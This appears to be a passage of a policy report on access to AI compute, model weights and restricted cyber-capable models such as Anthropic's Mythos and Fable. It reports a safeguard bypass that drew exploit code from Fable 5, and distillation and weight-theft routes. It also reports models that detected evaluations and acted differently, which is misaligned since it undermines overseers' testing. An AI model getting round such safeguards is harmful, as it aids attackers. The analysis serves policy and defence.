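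They also estimated the hardware behind papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. Teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams', and around 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. The other 70% were within the academic range, which suggests the divide is largest at the top. It is unclear how many papers this comparison covers. A chart caption gives 2,333, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519, with compute estimates for only 109 models.

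A third analysis, by Besiroglu and colleagues, covers about 1.2 million publications in 25 branches of machine learning. Where the use of compute-related words in abstracts rose by 10%, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%. They chose the words from abstracts describing models that took a lot of compute to train, many of which came from companies. The list includes "size", "engineering", "days" and "million", so the result may partly reflect how company researchers write.

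Authorship is an indirect measure of access because it covers only finished work. If a university turns down a request for GPUs, or a student picks a topic that needs less compute, no paper shows it. When a professor moves to Google and continues the same project, the academic share falls even though the university's cluster hasn't changed. Some academics also get compute by working with companies, and collaborations between companies and universities have accounted for about 20% of large models since 2012.

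Besiroglu and colleagues give four reasons for the divide. Only two, funding and access to clusters, directly concern access to compute. The others are a shortage of engineers and academics' wider range of interests, many of which need little compute. Academics have also turned to models that companies have trained. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Some of those researchers may have chosen BERT because they were short of compute, but others probably just found it useful.

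Later writers sometimes drop these qualifications. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, writes that Besiroglu and colleagues "show how unequal access to compute threatens academic contribution". Besiroglu and colleagues present the threat as a question in their subtitle, and their data show only that the academic share fell as compute use grew.

### What academics can train

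Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics for three weeks in April 2024, circulating a questionnaire by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions responded, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s. 41% said their cluster could not run one job across several machines, and one person reported waits of up to two or three days.

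*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* cites this survey on satisfaction with computing, which two-thirds of respondents rated at three out of five or lower. On the questionnaire, a three meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to", so it was not a neutral answer. Even a four meant difficulties with the most expensive experiments.

Two-thirds of 50 respondents is only 33 people. A random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and this sample was not random. People frustrated by a lack of GPUs had more reason to respond. Respondents can also be wrong about what their institutions have. One wrote that Swiss universities would soon share 1,000 H100s, but Khandelwal and colleagues checked and found that the number was 10,000.

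They then estimated how long such hardware would take to train well-known models from scratch. The table gives some of their results in days, for the fastest settings they found:

| Model | 2 RTX 3090s (about $4,000) | 4 A100s ($85,000) | 8 H100s ($250,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 109 | 18 | 4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 1,040 | 71 | 15 |
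| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 7,157 | 170 | 32 |

The original developers of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Training it on four A100s would take 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, which the paper rounds to a threefold reduction. With default settings, the same four chips would need 41 days. The drop from 41 to 18 days comes from software that uses the chips more efficiently, for instance by splitting the model's data between them.

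These times are extrapolations. For each setting, the researchers timed a few training steps on random data and multiplied by the number of steps in the full run, which for Pythia-1B is 143,000. The 18-day figure looks optimistic. The paper puts the model's training at 1.9 × 10²¹ operations and an A100's peak speed at 3.1 × 10¹⁴ per second. Four A100s running at peak speed would therefore need

1.9 × 10²¹ / (4 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.5 million seconds, or 17.7 days

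To finish in 18 days, the chips would have to run at about 98% of their peak speed throughout. At a more typical 40%, they would take 44 days, or 177 GPU-days, and most of the saving would disappear. The operation count is approximate and could be too high, but until someone completes such a run, 72 GPU-days is best treated as a lower limit.

Even so, the results show that an academic group with a few good GPUs can train a small model from scratch, which many people assume is impossible. Such a group is still far from being able to train a frontier model. Even at the rate in the table, four A100s would need about 260 years to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

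### Compute, talent and data

A larger survey seems to contradict this picture of frustrated academics. CSET surveyed AI researchers in the United States in mid-2022 and concluded in *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023) that compute was not their main constraint. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) describes the same survey in more detail.

For its survey, CSET compiled a list of 27,172 authors at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. It added 3,894 people in industry, found through LinkedIn. 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it. If everyone on both lists received an invitation, fewer than 2% responded.

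For their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. When asked what they would prioritise if their budget doubled, 52% chose hiring researchers or engineers and about a fifth chose compute.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence about constraints than the questions about changed plans, since skill can be essential to a project without being in short supply. Over the previous two years, respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or available researchers than because they lacked compute. For projects that they revised but kept, lack of compute and lack of available researchers did not differ significantly as reasons for the revision.

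The two surveys' findings are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Khandelwal and colleagues didn't ask about talent or data, so they couldn't have found that either mattered more than compute. In the CSET survey, 76% of respondents had revised a project at least "sometimes" because they lacked compute. Someone who needs both another engineer and more GPUs could be unhappy with their computing cluster and still spend new money on the engineer.

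The two surveys also reached different people at different times. CSET sampled a broad range of AI researchers, including many in robotics, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed a small group of academics, mostly students, almost two years later. Gelles and colleagues found that respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, especially if they were academics, so a survey with a larger share of these heavy users will find more concern about compute. Together, the two surveys suggest that a lack of compute inconveniences many researchers but is the main obstacle for a smaller group who train large models. That group may have grown since 2022.

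CSET's finding that academics and industry researchers used similar amounts of compute is harder to accept, because it is based on GPU-hours, which don't reflect chip speed. Gelles and colleagues compared the GPU-hours each respondent had used for their most compute-intensive project in five years and found no significant difference, but they acknowledge that academics may have used cheaper, slower chips. An hour on an A100 provides about 4.4 times as much computation as an hour on an RTX 3090, according to Khandelwal and colleagues' figures. Similar GPU-hours are therefore compatible with the fivefold hardware gap that Besiroglu and colleagues found at NeurIPS. Academics reported spending less, but this is also ambiguous, because many use university machines for free.

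CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, an online repository, contains the questionnaire and the analysis code, but research-ethics restrictions prevent CSET from releasing the answers, so other researchers can't check whether they differ by type of university or chip. Khandelwal and colleagues published the answers to their survey in anonymised form.

Neither survey provides much evidence about small companies or people who work alone. Of CSET's industry respondents, 84 worked for companies with more than 500 employees and only 17 for companies with fewer than 50. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed only academics, and they began by asking for the name of the respondent's institution. CSET also drew its sample from people who had published in leading venues or already had AI jobs, so it would have missed anyone kept out of the field by a lack of compute.

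### "Only 5% of Africa's AI talent"

The claim that 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the compute they need seems to come from "Only Five Percent of Africa's AI Talent Has The Compute Power It Needs", a 12 November 2024 article by Alexander Tsado, Ahura Al and Celina Lee. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* gives the figure for the "AI research community" instead of "AI talent", and refers to the compute needed for "complex tasks".

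Both changes affect the meaning. "Talent" could include students and software developers who do no research. Someone with enough compute to adapt an existing model, but not to train a new one, might have enough for their work but not for complex tasks. Either the original question was about complex tasks and the article's title is too broad, or the later version added that condition.

*Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) cites the same article for a different figure, that Africa has produced under 5% of the world's AI research since 2014. Readers could easily confuse this share of the world's research with the other figure, which is a share of African researchers.

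Neither citation gives the sample size or the sampling method. Even with a random sample, if five out of 100 people said they had enough compute, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 2% to 11%. If 50 out of 1,000 said so, it would be about 4% to 6.5%.

The closest figure from elsewhere comes from Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, in which 34% of respondents rated their access a four or a five. Only a five meant having no trouble running any experiment, so at most 34% of these academics, and probably fewer, had all the compute they needed. The sample included people at well-equipped universities. African researchers very likely have less compute than researchers in richer regions, but the 5% figure can't show how much less unless someone asks both groups the same question.

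### Money, skills and demand

People who say they lack access to compute may have any of several problems, and more GPUs would solve only some of them.

The problem is often money. Anyone with a credit card can rent GPUs, but 85% of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents had no budget to do so. Most depended on machines their universities had bought. Buying can be much cheaper than renting in the long run. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The comparison appears to leave out electricity and staff, so the true difference is probably smaller.

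Buying hardware is cheap only for those who can pay upfront. Training Pythia-1B on eight A100s costs about $800 if the cost of the server is spread over five years. A graduate student might well find $800, but the university must first find $160,000 for the server. A grant that covers only small purchases would help neither the student nor the university.

Skill also affects how much researchers can do with the same chips. Khandelwal and colleagues tested up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods for each model and set of GPUs, and found that the best was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median. Choosing a typical combination instead of the best would therefore slow a student down more than losing half the GPUs. Large clusters are even harder to use. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, they require dedicated staff, whom academic groups seldom have.

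*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* argues that social and institutional problems are often the main constraints on AI in science. Many scientists have no training in machine learning, and universities give little credit for the slow work of preparing data. The paper gives examples but does not measure how often each problem occurs. Its argument is still consistent with CSET's finding that researchers drop projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute.

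Low demand is the hardest explanation to test, because researchers choose projects to fit the compute they have. In the CSET survey, 43% of respondents had never rejected a project because of insufficient compute. Some presumably had enough, but others may have been like the respondent who wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". This person would look satisfied in most surveys and request no extra compute time, but might do different research with a larger cluster.

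### Public compute programmes

The United States, Britain, the European Union and India all offer researchers free or subsidised compute. The EU gives researchers and companies time on public supercomputers, and India subsidises the rental of GPUs from private providers. Gelles and colleagues put proposals for the US National AI Research Resource at $2.25 billion. A smaller pilot began in January 2024.

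The records of such programmes could be better evidence than publications or surveys, because they cover people who asked for compute and didn't get it. They would still need careful reading. Suppose a programme receives 400 applications for a total of 20 million GPU-hours, approves 200 of them and grants 4 million hours. It could truthfully say that it approved half of the applications or that it met a fifth of the demand. The second figure would exaggerate the shortage if applicants had padded their requests, as Nvidia may have done with its licence applications for China.

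Public compute programmes can reject proposals for reasons other than a shortage of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues want these programmes to favour work that companies neglect, such as research on AI safety or neglected tropical diseases. A programme that followed this advice might reject a good proposal for a commercial chatbot even if it had GPUs to spare.

Recipients may also not use all the hours they are granted. One respondent to CSET's survey warned that moving AI work to a new system takes technical staff. If many recipients left their hours unused, the programme might do more good by hiring engineers than by buying chips. More respondents wanted government grants (325) than compute (268), and only 148 wanted technical staff.

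Gelles and colleagues worry that public compute could widen the gap between researchers, since those who already use a lot of compute are best prepared to apply for more. A programme could check this by asking applicants how many GPU-hours they used in the previous year and comparing successful applicants' usage with that of researchers in general.

A programme with more good applications than it can support could choose among the equally good ones by lottery. The winners and losers would then have similar skills and ambitions on average, so later differences in their work would show what the extra compute had achieved more clearly than publication counts or satisfaction surveys alone can.

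### What a good measure would record

A useful record of access would include the hours a researcher requested and received, the waiting time, the price and the largest cluster available for a single job. It would also need the type of chip, because an H100 is nearly 11 times as fast as an RTX 3090, according to Khandelwal and colleagues.

Researchers with the same number of GPU-hours can differ greatly in which models they can train. One researcher might have eight A100s for nine days and another a single A100 for 72 days. Both have 1,728 GPU-hours, and both could train Pythia-1B by the estimates above. If the first had the eight GPUs for 77 days, they could also train Pythia-6.9B, but the second could not train it however long they had, because it doesn't fit on one A100 with any of the settings tested.

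Queues delay short jobs proportionally more than long ones. A three-day wait adds 17% to an 18-day training run, but it makes a two-hour test take 37 times as long. Researchers usually run many short tests before a long job, so an average wait that looks tolerable in an annual report could slow their work badly.

Records of compute prices should include who pays. Compute that is free to a student may be funded by a professor's grant or by a cloud company's donated credits. Marciniak argues that dependence on a few providers may steer academics towards research that suits those companies' platforms. Listing both kinds of compute simply as free would hide that risk.

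Universities already have much of this information. The software that manages a shared cluster normally logs how many GPUs each job requested, how long it waited and how long it ran. Universities could remove names from these logs and publish them in a common format so that others could compare them. The logs would leave out researchers who never submitted a job, so someone would have to ask a random sample of them why. The sample should include people at small companies and people with no institution.

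## Model weights and restricted access to models

Researchers who can't afford to train a model can often use one that someone else has trained. How freely they can use it depends on whether the developer publishes the weights or keeps them private and hosts the model.

### Why weights are harder to control than chips

Stealing 10,000 chips would mean removing 1,250 servers, at eight chips per server. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone inside the developer's network could copy it over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. The developer would still have the original and might not notice the theft.

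The person who copied the weights would still need hardware to run the model. An H100 normally has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would require 13 chips. Two eight-chip servers could run one copy of the model, and would cost about $500,000 at the price in Khandelwal and colleagues' study. Chip controls could limit how many people the thief served or how much further the thief trained the model, but they probably wouldn't stop a well-funded group from using the model.

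A developer can control who uses a model's weights only until the weights are leaked or released. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers it had approved. About a week later someone posted them on an internet forum, and after that Meta's approval made little difference to who could use them.

The developer of a hosted model keeps control of it after release and can cut off a single customer, block a subject for all users, or withdraw the model.

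### Protecting weights from theft

The most widely used scale for the security of weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
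| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' cyber units, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same units, in their highest-priority operations |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a study that identified 38 distinct ways to steal model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. One of the study's authors runs Irregular, a security company. The estimates are expert judgements that nobody can check against a record of thefts, because a successful spy leaves no public record and a developer that has never detected a theft may have missed one.

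Researchers have since begun turning the top level, SL5, into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions. Only such an operation could really test that claim, so the cautious wording is appropriate.

Developers' statements about their own security are hard to place on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had adopted its "ASL-3" security standard, which doesn't aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, so adopting it doesn't mean the company has reached RAND's SL3. One of the standard's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying one terabyte would take more than nine days, which gives the security team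 much longer to notice the copying. Outsiders mostly have to rely on a developer's own account of how well such measures work, because publishing the details would help attackers.

Weights may be easier to protect than the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. However, a thief could use stolen weights immediately, whereas a competitor who learned a better training method would still have to train a model.

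### The licence requirement for closed weights

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included the first worldwide US export controls on model weights. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that they applied to closed weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would have reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 allied countries. Recipients in those countries could have obtained weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met US security requirements. The controls also covered weights that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US rules.

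The rule didn't cover published weights, so a developer that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one Indian company could have published them for the entire world. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. Each time a more powerful open-weight model came out, some closed models would have been released from control, so the rule's reach depended on how far open-weight models lagged behind. The exemption made sense because there is little point in guarding a model if anyone can download a better one. But officials would have had to decide which of two models was more powerful, and that can depend on the task.

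The government never enforced the control, which lapsed in practice with the rest of the rule in May 2025. So nobody knows how officials would have compared models or whether developers would have published more weights to avoid licensing.

### Distillation

A competitor that can't get a model's weights can still distill the model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the replies. Distillation works best when the replies include the reasoning behind each answer, so some developers show customers only a summary of that reasoning.

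Buying enough answers to distill a model is cheap by the standards of AI development. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own R1 model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, cost $50 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, 800,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would cost $40,000, and answers five times as long would cost $200,000. The main obstacle is getting that many answers before the developer notices and closes the account.

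Studies have found different results on how much ability distillation transfers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests of knowledge and skill showed almost no improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. By contrast, the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 became much better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning and concentrated on subjects in which it could check the answers. Someone distilling a model through another company's service wouldn't see the hidden reasoning and often couldn't check the answers.

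The main claims about distillation in 2026 come from the companies that say they are its victims. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it had previously identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's capabilities and train competing models "in authoritarian countries". In the announcement, Anthropic didn't name the companies or say how many requests they made. Anthropic is well placed to detect such attempts because it can see account records that outsiders can't, but it has a commercial interest in portraying its rivals' progress as copying.

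Even complete account records would not be enough to determine how much distillation helped a rival. A customer who sends a million systematic questions may be distilling a model or testing it before a large purchase. If a rival did train on the answers, its engineers, data and chips also contributed to the result. To measure the effect of distillation, the rival would have to train the same model with and without the answers and compare the two.

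Anthropic uses a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to detect attempts to distill Fable 5, and it sends flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This protects Fable's answers, but the distiller still gets Opus's, which may be better than anything the distiller's own model can produce. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic strengthened these safeguards in November.

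Distilling a model whose weights are withheld is slower than stealing the weights and copies the model less completely. The distiller captures only what it thinks to ask about, and it needs its own chips to train another model on the answers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its first users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover their use.

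Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. After working with existing partners, the security industry and the US government, Anthropic itself chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement gives the number of organisations admitted but not the number that asked to join, and it doesn't describe any way to contest a refusal.

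The programme covered very little of the need that Anthropic itself describes. In the same announcement, the company says "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. If that means at least 200,000, the roughly 200 partners were no more than 0.1% of that number.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

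In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic also said that releasing such a model to everyone would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, saying that its safeguards were now robust enough. Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, was the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

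Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation. They originally sent all of these to Opus 4.8, and Fable notified the user each time. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic deliberately made its classifiers too strict. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards reaches only harmless material. The extra blocking mostly affects legitimate users. If the classifiers flag 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 is malicious, at least 97.5% of the flagged sessions are innocent.

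Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks.

Anthropic relaxed the classifiers over the following months. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, intervened 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reduced interventions further in November, by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology.

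If the two sets of figures are comparable, a user who encountered 100 cybersecurity blocks in June would have encountered about 16 by November. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they don't show how many blocks were mistakes. The company says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1, but outsiders can't judge whether relaxing them weakened security without knowing how many harmful requests get through.

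### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after it became available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an export control order on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

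The order gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It reported that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the suspension took almost no dangerous capability away from attackers. But the government may have worried less about what the researchers obtained than about how they got past the safeguards within days of release. Someone else might have used a similar method to reach more dangerous abilities.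 Because the government didn't explain its decision, the only detailed account is Anthropic's, and Anthropic had an incentive to play down the flaw.

On 26 June, officials let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's posts describe negotiation and technical work with the government, but no hearing or formal appeal. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

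Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's commentary, calls the June order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights covered sending them to another country or company, while the June order restricted people's use of a model whose weights stayed where they were. The order could work only because Anthropic hosted the model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the government could have ordered it to take them down but could not have retrieved the copies people had already downloaded.

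The dispute also showed that developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners have since begun drafting a standard. The proposal scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. But the companies drafting the standard also sell the models, or access to them, so they would benefit if it made suspensions harder to justify.

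### Who qualifies for Mythos

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it again described them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. At first only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The technology site tbreak, in the United Arab Emirates, could not confirm whether anyone in that country would get it.

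In October Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which previously covered only weaker models. A separate programme covers the life sciences. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as they stood in early December, set out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Simulating attacks with permission, writing exploits | Testing power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers |
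| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual needs a paid subscription and government-issued photo ID. For Red Team Access, organisations must also run background checks and control the devices their staff use. A security-testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm without either must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. A skilled person who works alone can't get Red Team Access.

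Under the October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic might refuse an organisation if it could not verify the applicant or if the applicant's main business was not defence against cyberattacks. The company also considered whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access, and it was more cautious about applicants that mainly served the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These criteria make sense for security, but they leave a lot to Anthropic's judgement. Two similar firms in different countries could also get different answers because of their countries' laws, which neither firm can change.

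A rejected applicant can keep using the public models and reapply after seven days. The programme's rules don't mention an appeal to a different reviewer, although Anthropic mentions appeals in its separate instructions on identity checks. The rules also don't give the number of applications, approvals or refusals. With those numbers, broken down by country and size of organisation, outsiders could see whether small or foreign applicants fare worse than others with similar qualifications.

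### OpenAI's restricted cyber functions

OpenAI uses a similar system and decides who qualifies for access. When it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave the strongest cyber functions only to a small group. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) had reported that OpenAI let only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners use its cyber models without restrictions.

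Security professionals can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant reported that the programme turned him down even though his identity check had succeeded. A support representative told him that OpenAI could not override or explain the result, and that the programme "does not support retries or appeals". He also said that Anthropic had verified him at once and that OpenAI had approved a colleague on his team.

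He suspected a software fault, and he may have been right, since the website kept prompting him to try again. His case doesn't show how often OpenAI refuses qualified people. The support representative's answer matters more, because without reasons or an appeal, an applicant can't tell a mistake from a deliberate refusal, and OpenAI may never learn of its mistakes.

### Access for outside evaluators

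In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that safety auditors need more than the "black-box" access ordinary customers have, which only lets them send requests and read the answers. A model may behave well on every question the auditors ask but still behave badly on one they didn't think of.

With "white-box" access, auditors can examine the model's weights and internal calculations. They can search mathematically for inputs that cause bad behaviour instead of guessing at them. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability returns. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents about the training data, the development process and the developer's own tests.

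Auditors don't necessarily need a copy of a model's weights to have white-box access, so a developer could grant it and still keep the weights secret. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or send their analyses to be run on its computers. Either way, the developer keeps control of the weights but can also see what the auditors are looking for.

Terms of service are another obstacle. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues pointed out that companies can suspend researchers' accounts for behaviour that safety testing requires. They asked companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Anthropic now has a programme for researchers to report bypasses of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

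Tiered release makes black-box testing even less informative. A university group that tests Fable on a set of hacking problems will get a weaker model's answers to many of them. The group can see when this happens, but it can't find out what Fable would have done unless the developer lets it use a version without the safeguards.

Some evaluators get more access. Anthropic says that before it launched Fable 5, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped it test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but the UK institute made progress towards one in what Anthropic calls "a brief initial testing window". If testers were still making progress when their time ran out, their failure to find a universal jailbreak may be due more to the length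 of the test than to the strength of the safeguards.

In June Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to its models and their safeguards, along with computing power and staff to help them. The commitment covers agencies that Anthropic or the government has chosen, so it doesn't help an academic critic whom neither would have picked.

The British institute, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates models) and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Help Net Security reports that both versions expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The finding is also a strong argument for the access that Casper and colleagues recommend, because if a model can recognise a test and act differently, evaluators who can look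 inside it may learn things that its answers don't reveal.

### Security and fairness

The security case for tiered access starts from the fact that a model that finds a flaw can help a company fix it or a criminal exploit it. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows vulnerability that was already public. Many organisations take days or weeks to install a security update, so a criminal with such a model could attack them long before they had installed it.

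If defenders get the model first, they can fix some of their software before attackers catch up. Anthropic says its first partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Fixing a web browser or an operating system benefits everyone who uses it, not just the partner that makes it. But Anthropic also says that checking, reporting and patching are now the bottleneck. If partners haven't yet fixed most of the flaws, the 10,000 figure overstates what the head start achieved.

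The head start is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. If one of them publishes its model's weights, Anthropic's access tiers will no longer keep attackers from getting comparable capabilities, but they will still deny Anthropic's model to the defenders it turned away. Developers should therefore revisit their restrictions as alternatives appear, because the case for restricting a model weakens.

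The fairness argument against tiered access is that it favours organisations that already have many advantages. The launch partners for Mythos Preview included several of the world's richest companies. Selecting partners by how many people an attack on them would affect does the most good per organisation, but it leaves out hospitals, schools and local governments that run their own software and have few security staff. An attack on any one of these would affect fewer people than an attack on Microsoft, but there are far more of them.

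In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) describe such gaps by whether people can use an AI agent at all, how good it is and how many they can run. They argue that these gaps matter more for agents than for earlier tools because agents can compete directly with one another on their owners' behalf. For example, a security firm whose agents run on Mythos could outbid one whose agents run on a public model, then use the income to widen its lead. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure whether this has happened.

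Permission has become a bigger barrier than price. The price of output fell 68%, from $125 per million tokens for Mythos Preview in April to $40 for Mythos 5.2 in November. A firm that Anthropic rejects can't get access by paying more.

Publishing the weights would remove the need for permission, but it wouldn't make access equal. Sharp and colleagues point out that users of open-weight models need their own chips and engineers, which favours those with money. A hosted model spares them that expense but leaves them dependent on the provider, as Fable 5's users discovered in June. People with few alternatives are likely to depend on such services most, so a sudden suspension would hurt them more than it would hurt a company that can quickly switch models.

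Developers can share some of the benefit of a model without giving everyone the unrestricted version. Large business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws, even if they haven't joined the verification programme. An approved security firm can use Mythos on a client's behalf and give the client a finished report, provided Anthropic has authorised the service and the client never gives the model instructions. A small hospital could get its software checked this way without qualifying for access itself, though it would have to pay the firm and trust it with a list of the software's weaknesses.

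## Whether restricting compute holds back AI capabilities

The United States restricts China's access to chips because it expects Chinese developers with less compute to build weaker models, or to build the same models later. Chinese models trail American ones, usually by several months, but the gap alone doesn't prove that the controls caused it. Mistral, a French company, doesn't face these controls, and its models trail too. In late 2024, its best model scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 in the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, although Mistral used about six times as much training compute.

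### No record of the alternative

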